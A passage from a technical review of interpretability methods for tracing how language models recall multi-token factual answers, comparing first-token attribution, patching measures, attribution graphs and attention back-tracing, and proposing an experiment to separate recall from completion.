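The third row is surprising because probability and log probability always rise and fall together, and at any single step they would rank the input tokens in the same order. The overall rankings can differ because Integrated Gradients adds up many steps, and probability gives more weight to steps where the output token is already likely.

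First-token studies also differ in what they measure. Meng and colleagues measured changes in probability, Geva and colleagues measured relative changes in probability in their attention experiments, and Yan and Jia used raw scores for much of their analysis. Their rankings of what matters may therefore differ even when they examine the same token. Nguyen's comparisons all use one attribution method, though, so they don't show how much the rankings would differ under patching or attention knockout.

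The percentages are less certain than they look. In theory, the credits from Integrated Gradients add up to the total change in the score, as in the invented tables, but in this model they often didn't. In a test on 60 of the questions, the median discrepancy was 47% of the total change, even with 200 steps. Most of it arose because the model switched between experts along the path, and holding its choice of experts fixed reduced the discrepancy to 17%. The rankings were still informative, because removing tokens in order of importance damaged the prediction more than removing them in random order for 91% of the output tokens.

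### Credit to the prefix doesn't clear the prompt

Analyzing only the first token can overstate the prompt's contribution to an answer. The opposite mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, is to conclude that the prompt didn't matter because the answer prefix receives a large share of the credit.

His example is a model that has put a false claim into a summary of a document. Someone runs an attribution method on the false word and finds that most of the credit goes to the summary's preceding words and little to the document. This result only shows which words helped predict the false word. A passage in the document may still have caused the model to start the false claim, and the rest could then follow from that start. The result therefore doesn't rule out the document as a source of the error, or show that the fix must lie in how the model generates text. Finding the passage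 requires an analysis that holds the summary fixed and divides the credit among the words of the document.

The invented figures for "York" could be misread in the same way. The prefix contributes 4.0 of 4.2 nats, or 95%, but the model wrote "New" because of the question. The crossed-cue control of Sok and colleagues showed that the question can also directly affect the second token, so a large share for the prefix doesn't prove that the model ignored everything else.

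Nguyen also gives a case in which the prefix and the prompt contribute different things. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help predict that an adjective comes next, while "black" determines which adjective it is. A method that can credit any token will emphasise "Le chien est" when used to explain "noir", but "black" is the useful answer if the aim is to find the source of the word's meaning. Similarly, "New" and the question can each contribute to "York".

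### Attribution over a longer answer

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B's answers to ambiguous questions, the credit attributed to the question declines much more slowly than it would if the model used the question only to start an answer. If the model then relied only on the part of the answer already written, that credit should drop sharply after the first token.

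They replaced the computation of each MLP with a transcoder, an approximation that splits it into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then estimated how much each feature at the prompt's positions contributed to each generated token:

$$A_{j \to t} = h_j\,\frac{\partial \tilde{\ell}_t}{\partial h_j}.$$

The activation of feature $j$ is $h_j$, and $\tilde{\ell}_t$ is the score of generated token $t$ minus the average score over the whole vocabulary. The total size of these contributions was largest at the first one or two generated tokens, then fell gradually, but was still more than half its peak at position 31.

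The features that mattered changed faster than the total. Cho and colleagues compared the 100 most important features for pairs of tokens in the same answer. Tokens close together shared many of these features, but by about ten tokens apart, they shared no more than tokens from two different answers to the same question. In a three-token name like "New York City", the first and last tokens are only two apart, so the features behind "New" might overlap a good deal with those behind "City". This extrapolates from ordinary sentences, though, and the features could change more sharply inside a name.

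They also recalculated the contributions with the generated tokens included as possible sources. The prompt dominated early on, the two sources were about equal near position 25, and by position 30 the prompt contributed 45% and the generated text 55%. This is consistent with Nguyen's experiment, which used shorter answers. The generated tokens outweighed the question there, but the question was only part of the prompt. With the system prompt and chat template included, the prompt received 71%, so it dominated in both studies for answers of that length.

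The first generated token in these results usually isn't the first token of the fact. Asked who sang a certain song, the model might begin "The song" and repeat the title before it names a singer. A first-token analysis of that answer would explain the word "The", and the largest contributions at the first one or two positions would help explain how the model starts a sentence. Meng et al. and Geva et al. avoid this problem by using prompts that stop just before the answer.

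An intervention by Cho and colleagues gave some support to measuring the whole answer. They picked the ten features with the largest average contribution over all generated tokens and adjusted them in the direction that should favour the answer. This raised the average score of the answer's tokens by 0.232, while the opposite adjustment lowered it by 0.093. Features chosen from the first token alone had smaller effects in the same directions. Features chosen for their effect on the whole answer should do better on a measure of it, so it is more informative that the first-token features also affected the score.

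### When an average reflects only some of its cases

A first-token study can also mislead by averaging over facts the model handles differently. A correct token doesn't prove that the model recalled the fact, since it may guess that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. Saynova and colleagues therefore built PRISM, a method for making datasets that separate four cases.

- **Exact recall:** the prediction is correct and stable across rewordings, the subject is well known, and no obvious shortcut explains the answer.
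- **Heuristics:** the prediction is stable, but the subject is made up, so the model must be using a cue such as the sound of the name.
- **Guesswork:** the prediction is of the right type but appears for only one wording, and the subject is little known.
- **Generic text:** the next word isn't a fact at all.

A prediction counted as stable if it was among the model's top three for at least five rewordings. To find shortcuts, the researchers looked for overlap between subject and answer, names that suggest a country or city, and prompts that produce the same answer when "he" or "it" replaces the subject.

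They then repeated causal tracing and attention knockout on each case separately. The table shows roughly how much the predicted token's probability fell in GPT-2 XL when knockout stopped the last position from attending to part of the prompt.

| Case | Example | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristics | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | Little effect | 20% |
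| Guesswork | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues reported figures of up to 60% for the subject and 35–45% for the other words, which lie between those for exact recall and those for guesswork. Saynova and colleagues suggest that the earlier study averaged over both kinds of prediction.

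In causal tracing, only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject, the site that Meng and colleagues identified. No position stood out for heuristics, and guesswork depended more on late layers at the last position. But a mixture of 330 cases of exact recall, 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork produced the same pattern as exact recall alone. Concluding from this pattern that these MLPs were decisive would have been wrong for the 67% of cases that were heuristics or guesswork.

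For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that restoring an MLP recovers 0.30 of the answer's probability in exact recall, 0.02 in heuristics and 0.01 in guesswork. With equal numbers of each, the average is 0.11. That would look like a clear effect, although it's close to absent in two of the three groups.

Part of the imbalance may come from confident predictions, which have more probability to lose and recover. Saynova and colleagues therefore divided each effect by the drop that the noise had caused:

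$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{\left|p_{\text{normal}} - p_{\text{noisy}}\right|}.$$

Normalising gives every fact the same scale. It weakened the peak at the subject in the mixture but didn't remove it, so separating the cases is safer.

The original samples may well mix exact recall with other ways of answering. Of the 1,209 prompts, 510 could have been answered through a shortcut, and 365 have subjects so little known that the model probably hadn't memorised the fact, with some prompts in both groups. About 478, or 40%, look like exact recall. A shortcut label means only that the model could have used one, and Saynova and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the earlier results came from a mixture. Their tests on exact recall also strengthen the original finding, because the peak at the subject is clearest in those tests.

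Partial answers are still a problem in PRISM. For Llama 2, the correct prediction could be a fragment, such as "Bed" for Bedford. When prompted for the citizenship of a person with a made-up Korean name, the model predicted "South", which is taken as the start of "South Korea" but could just as well be the start of "South Africa".

Averaging over different kinds of names could mislead in the same way as averaging over different kinds of prediction. In a sample that mixes "Seattle" with "The Beatles" and "San Antonio", the first token gives most of the fact in some answers and little in others. The average could show strong recall at the first token only because of names like "Seattle". Grouping the facts by how many plausible answers share the first token would reveal this.

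### When the first token is enough

The best argument for analyzing the first token is that it isolates recall. At that point the model has no part of the answer to complete, so any preference for the right name has to come from the prompt and the weights. Experiments by Sok and colleagues also suggest that errors tend to begin at the first token.

Measuring the whole answer can obscure the fact, because the measurement also reflects everything else the model writes. Cho and colleagues sampled 500 answers to the question about the song and grouped them by both meaning and internal contributions, averaged over all tokens. The three broadest groups differed in style, such as whether the song title was in bold, while the artist varied widely within each group. The first token of the artist's name would be a better target than an average over the sentence for finding where a model recalls the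 artist.

A first-token result can stand for the recall of the whole answer under four conditions.

1. The scored token is the start of the answer, not of a sentence that contains it, and the prompt doesn't already include part of the answer.
2. That token is enough to single out the answer among the plausible ones.
3. The model goes on to finish the answer correctly.
4. The conclusion is about where the model retrieves the fact, not how it writes the rest of the name.

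The main finding of Meng and colleagues meets these conditions fairly well. It's a claim about retrieval, and they checked that the model's text named the correct answer. Many answers in their dataset are single common words, such as "French" or "Apple", for which the first token is probably the whole answer. The finding meets the conditions less well for prompts that give away part of the answer and for longer names that share their first token with other names.

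The study by Yan and Jia meets the third condition for every answer, but the second condition is harder to meet for songs and films than for cities. The first tokens of "Beijing" and "Shanghai" are distinctive, whereas "The" could begin thousands of film titles. Yan and Jia found that attention promoted the answers' first tokens much more clearly for cities than for songs or films. Attention may play a smaller part in recalling titles, or it may carry information about a particular film that hardly shows up in the score for "The".

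## How can a whole answer be traced?

Several methods can trace an answer beyond its first token, but they measure different things. The original tests mainly covered arithmetic, reading comprehension and written-out reasoning, so any judgment of how well the methods would work on a recalled name such as "New York City" is partly inference.

| Method | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Next-token patching | How much a component affects each answer token when the earlier ones are correct |
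| Joint-token patching | How much a component affects the model's probabilities for whole answers |
| Summed attribution | How much each input token contributes to the answer tokens, added together |
| Attribution graph | How much each prompt token contributes, directly or through answer tokens already written |
| Token back-tracing | Which earlier tokens and attention heads supplied information for a given token |

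### Patching step by step or over the whole answer

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines two patching measures for answers of more than one token. Both compare the normal model's probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $\tilde p$ after a change to one component. They use the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

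$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{\tilde p(t)}.$$

Next-token patching adds up the divergence at each step, with the correct earlier tokens $y^*$ in place:

$$D_{\text{next}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{i-1}) \,\|\, \tilde p(\cdot \mid q, y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{i-1})\big).$$

Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole sequences. For two tokens, it becomes

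$$D_{\text{joint}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y_1 \mid q) \,\|\, \tilde p(y_1 \mid q)\big) + \sum_{y_1} p(y_1 \mid q)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y_2 \mid q, y_1) \,\|\, \tilde p(y_2 \mid q, y_1)\big).$$

Next-token patching and joint-token patching differ only in how they treat the second token. Next-token patching takes the correct first token as given, while joint-token patching averages over every first token the model might have written.

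That difference can reverse a result. In an invented example, the right answer is "New York", but the model starts with "Los" 90% of the time and "New" only 10% of the time. Component A matters only after "New", where switching it off lowers the probability of "York" from 0.95 to 0.50. Component B matters only after "Los", where switching it off lowers the probability of "Angeles" by the same amount. In each case, the remaining probability goes to a single other token.

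| Component switched off | Next-token patching | Joint-token patching |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 nats | 0.05 nats |
| B | 0 | 0.45 nats |

Next-token patching picks out A, which the model needs to finish the correct answer, while joint-token patching picks out B, which has more effect on what the model would actually write. If the model gave "New" a probability close to 1, the two measures would nearly agree. The choice of measure therefore matters most for questions that the model gets wrong or that have several acceptable answers.

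Joint-token patching also takes much more computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an exact calculation for a three-token answer would have to cover 10 billion possible two-token beginnings. An experimenter could instead sample answers from the normal model and average $\log p(y) - \log \tilde p(y)$, though this adds some random error. Next-token patching needs only one normal run and one patched run for each component.

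Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 connections between components, so measuring the effect of each one separately would take a lot of computation. Sun therefore estimated the effects from gradients, which give scores for all the connections at once. A gradient taken only at the model's normal state would not work, because the KL divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Sun instead averaged gradients over five steps between the normal state and the replacement.

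Sun used next-token patching and did not test the joint version. In one experiment, Gemma-2-2B added pairs of numbers with one to eight digits each. The important connections fell into about five groups, depending on which number was longer and by how much, so the measure can distinguish related tasks. But Sun added the effects over all the tokens of each sum, so the result doesn't show whether the model computes the first digits of an answer in the same way as the last ones.

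Neither measure shows whether a change made the right answer more or less likely, because the KL divergence is never negative. To find out, we have to measure the probability of the correct token.

### Adding up credit over the answer

Attribution to input tokens can cover a whole answer in the same additive way. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score the contribution of input token $i$ to the answer token at position $t$, then sum over positions:

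$$A_i = \sum_t M_i^{(t)}\left(\beta\, S_i^{(t)} + \gamma\, I_i^{(t)}\right).$$

To compute the score for one answer token, they proceed as follows.

1. Follow attention through the layers to find what share of the paths ending at the current position leads back to token $i$, weighted by the size of the vectors the heads read. This share is $M$.
2. Estimate how sharply the log probability of the answer token curves as the vector for token $i$ changes. This is $S$.
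3. Mask token $i$ and measure how far the model's prediction moves, again as a KL divergence. This is $I$.
4. Multiply and add as in the formula, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.5.

Pramanik and colleagues include curvature because a gradient can be zero even where a larger change to the input would affect the output. Their example is the function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, which is flat at $(0, 0)$ but rises to 0.1 when $x_1$ reaches 2.1. The curvature at $(0, 0)$ is also zero, so only the masking step could detect the effect in this case, though curvature helps with smoother functions.

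The test that scored whole answers used a passage from a story joined to a science passage that contained the answer to a question. It measured whether the method highlighted the words that supported the answer. The method scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. Its score fell to 0.72 without the curvature term and to 0.64 without the attention paths.

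Two language models had marked the supporting words, and human experts who checked 200 examples found the marks mostly accurate. But the prompt contained every answer, so the test provides little evidence about how models recall facts from their weights. Some of the paper's other results are hard to interpret. For example, one score can't exceed 1 because it is the difference between two shares of the credit, but the reported values reach 5.1.

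The method took 455 seconds for 1,000 examples on the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, or 245 seconds with approximations that slightly reduced its quality. The paper gives the same 455 seconds for inputs of 512 and 1,024 tokens, so the timing is only a rough guide. Running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of answer tokens, so a three-token name would take a second or two.

For "New York City", the sum would combine the subject's contributions to "New", "York" and "City". It would leave out the subject's indirect effect on "York" through "New", because each term treats the earlier answer tokens as given.

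### Passing credit back through the answer

An attribution graph includes that route. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes CAGE, a framework that builds such a graph from any existing attribution method.

1. Apply the method to each generated token, giving credit to the prompt and to all earlier generated tokens.
2. Set negative credits to zero and scale the rest so that each token's credits add up to 1. Together they form a matrix $A$, with one row for each token.
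3. Pass the credit that a generated token receives back to that token's own sources, and repeat until all of it has reached the prompt.
4. Add up the results for the answer tokens of interest.

Step 3 has an exact formula:

$$C = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A\,(I - A)^{-1}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and each further power of $A$ covers paths one step longer. The series ends because credit only moves to earlier tokens. In the following invented example, the last two columns show the credit after step 3.

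| Token | Subject | Relation | "New" | "York" | Subject, traced | Relation, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.6 | 0.4 | | | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| York | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| City | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The subject directly receives 0.7 of the 3 units of credit for the answer, or 23%. After tracing, it receives 1.71 units, or 57%. (Walker and Ewetz also give a simpler sum for a single token. Applied literally to "City", it would miss the path from "New" through "York" and recover only 52% of the credit.)

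They tested CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. In one type of test, they deleted the prompt's sentences in order of credit and measured how quickly the original output became less likely. CAGE did better than adding up direct credit in all 120 comparisons, although some margins were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185. On maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, CAGE spread credit more evenly over the relevant sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons.

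*Tokengeist* (2026) also supports tracing in steps. Following credit back through conversations one turn at a time raised the share of true sources found on one benchmark from 18% to 87%. Longer chains take more computation to follow, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a method called FlashTrace that stops after a limited number of steps.

These results concern sentences and conversation turns. A name normally lies within one sentence, so a graph of sentences can't separate "New" from "York". CAGE can also work on single tokens, and a three-token answer would need only three rows of attribution. The matrix calculation takes little compute by comparison.

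The traced totals can't distinguish recall from completion, because tracing always gives all the credit to the prompt, whether the model recalled "York" from the question or predicted it from "New" alone. The direct credits in $A$ are more useful, since they show how much "York" drew on "New". Setting negative values to zero also discards anything that counted against a token. But when Walker and Ewetz removed both that step and the scaling, the values exploded and changed sign as they passed through the graph.

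### Following attention heads backwards

Token back-tracing identifies both which tokens mattered and which components carried the information, whereas attribution graphs show only the tokens. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* for answers in which the model writes out its reasoning, such as "Harry Potter is a fictional character. Fictional characters cannot book flights." Starting from a token of interest, they repeat three steps.

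1. Change a few words of the input so that the model would predict something else, and use activation patching to find the five attention heads with the largest direct effect on the original token.
2. Find the two earlier tokens to which these heads attend most.
3. Repeat the search from those tokens, and continue back to the question.

Tracing back from "fictional" leads to "Harry Potter". Tracing back from the final "no" leads through the conclusion and the word "Thus" to the facts stated earlier. Wang and colleagues measure the predicted token's probability as a share of the top ten tokens' total probability, to avoid picking out heads that merely promote every plausible word.

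In a test of the results, switching off the ten most important heads in Gemma2-9B lowered the probability of the predicted token by 30–60%, while switching off ten random heads lowered it by at most 2%. The heads therefore matter, but the traced path may still be incomplete, because the method keeps only the strongest few connections at each step and can miss many weak ones that matter together.

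Activation patching is also slow. Wang and colleagues put it at about five minutes per example for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100 chip, so 1,000 examples would take about 83 hours.

In "New York City", back-tracing could show whether the heads that help produce "York" attend to "Liberty" or to the word "in". It would be less useful for detecting bigram prediction, because an MLP at the position of "New" can raise the score of "York" without any head attending to another position. A strong attention weight also does not prove influence, since the vector that a head reads may contribute very little.

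One of Wang and colleagues' modifications to patching could help find a planned name. At "Thus", they found information about the final "no" in the middle layers, but it had almost vanished by the last layer. Ordinary patching would miss this information because it measures the effect on the model's output, so they measured the effect on a reading taken from a middle layer. Ordinary patching would have the same problem with a plan for "City" held at "in", because the model's output there is "New".

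### What a total hides

Suppose one attention head reads information from "Liberty" and an MLP predicts "York" from "New". The effects below are invented.

| Component | Effect on "New" | Effect on "York" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| MLP | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The two components look equally important to a single process that writes "New York" if we compare only their totals. The separate columns show that one mainly contributes to "New" and the other contributes only to "York".

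Daniels and colleagues studied a toy model with separate circuits for the first and second elements of a sequence. If they had searched for connections that lowered the combined error, they might have found a single circuit and no sign of a division, so a total could be misleading.

Averaging has the same effect as summing. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages the credit for each prompt token over all generated tokens and discards the credit that goes to generated tokens. This summarizes which parts of the prompt mattered, but it doesn't show at which positions they mattered or how much the answer prefix contributed. Cho and colleagues instead recalculated the credit at each position and could see it shift from the prompt towards the generated text.

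Reporting each position separately takes almost no extra computation, since calculating a total already produces the separate values. Aligning answers by the decisive token as well as by position also helps, because an average over all second tokens would mix "Delhi" in "New Delhi" with "ardo" in "Leonardo".

### An experiment to separate recall from completion

The following experiment, offered here as a proposal, would use existing methods to compare these mechanisms at every token of the same recalled names.

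1. Collect facts whose answers have at least two tokens and which a model completes correctly by itself. Keep the answer out of the prompt. Half the names should have a beginning that is unique among answers of that type, and half should share theirs with other plausible answers. Match the two groups for length and for how often the names occur in text.
2. At each answer position, block attention to one part of the input at a time and measure the change for the correct token.
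3. Replace the first answer token with the beginning of a different name and measure what the model writes next.
4. Score the model's components separately at each position and compare the rankings.

Step 2 blocks the subject, the relation, the prompt's last word and the answer prefix. The last word is blocked separately because the model could store a plan for the whole name there. In "The Statue of Liberty is located in", the relation would be "is located", and "in" would be blocked by itself.

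Blocking can't remove the token at the current position, because its vector is the starting point of the computation. When the model predicts "York", the only answer token in the input is "New", at the current position. Blocking can therefore test the prefix's effect only from the third token onwards, and testing its effect on the second token requires replacing the first token instead. A three-token name needs nine blocked runs for each range of layers tested: three each for the subject and the relation, two for the last word and one for the prefix.

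The accounts make different predictions. In the table, "ardo" follows "Leon", and "Delhi" follows "New" in answer to "The capital of India is".

| Part blocked | Token measured | Recall only at the first token | Recall up to the decisive token | Whole name planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | First token of either name | Large drop | Large drop | Large drop |
| Subject | "ardo" | Little change | Little change | Little change |
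| Subject | "Delhi" | Little change | Large drop | Little change |
| Last word of prompt | "Delhi" | Little change | Little change, unless the model reads the relation there | Large drop |

Blocking the relation should lower the probability of "Delhi" only if the model is still recalling the answer at that decisive token. If the model relies on "New York" as a sequence, blocking the prefix should greatly lower the probability of a third token such as "City", though a plan for the whole answer could make up for some of the loss.

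For step 3, an experimenter could put "San" after questions about several capitals whose names don't begin with it. A model that completes names from the prefix alone would give the same probabilities after "San" whatever the question. If "Delhi" were unusually probable after the question about India, some information about the right answer must still be affecting the prediction. Combining the replacement with blocking would help to show whether that information comes from a plan or a second recall. The extra probability should disappear when the prompt's last word is blocked if it comes from a plan, and when the subject is blocked if the model is recalling again.

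Step 4 would use the separate terms of next-token patching without summing them. Sun compares circuits by the rank correlation of their connections' scores, and the same statistic could compare the circuits for the first and second answer tokens. This comparison needs a baseline, because two samples of facts will give somewhat different rankings even at the same position. Comparing two random halves of the facts at one position would provide it.

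If recall continues to the decisive token, the ranking of components should be similar for "New" and "Delhi" but different for "ardo". If completion has its own components, the correlation between the rankings for first tokens and for later tokens such as "ardo" should fall well below the baseline. A low correlation would not be enough to show simple completion, because a plan could also involve different components at the second token, where heads would read a stored name instead of information about India.

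### What the experiment could miss

Blocking attention to the subject doesn't remove subject information that earlier layers have already copied to other positions. Wang and colleagues found facts about the subject at the end of the question, several words after the subject, but virtually none at the position just before it. If the model can get information about India from the position of "is" when it processes "New", blocking attention to "India" may barely affect its prediction of "Delhi", even though the model still depends on the question.

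A further run could replace the whole question with another while keeping "New" in place, which would show the question's total effect. Another could stop every position after "India" except "New" from attending to "India". If the model still produces "Delhi", then attention from "New" to "India" is enough to recover the second token.

Backup components, like the alternative routes that Hochman and colleagues found, can also hide an effect. Blocking wide ranges of layers and switching off groups of heads reduces this risk. But larger interventions disturb the model more, so each one needs a control in which the experimenter blocks the same number of unrelated words or switches off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

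Measuring only probability could create a false difference between first and later tokens. Suppose blocking the subject reduces the correct token's logit lead over its only competitor by 3. If the lead was 1, the token's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12. If the lead was 8, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993. Later tokens often start with a large lead, so they could appear not to depend on the subject even when it contributes just as much to their logits. The experiment should therefore record the lead as well as the probability.
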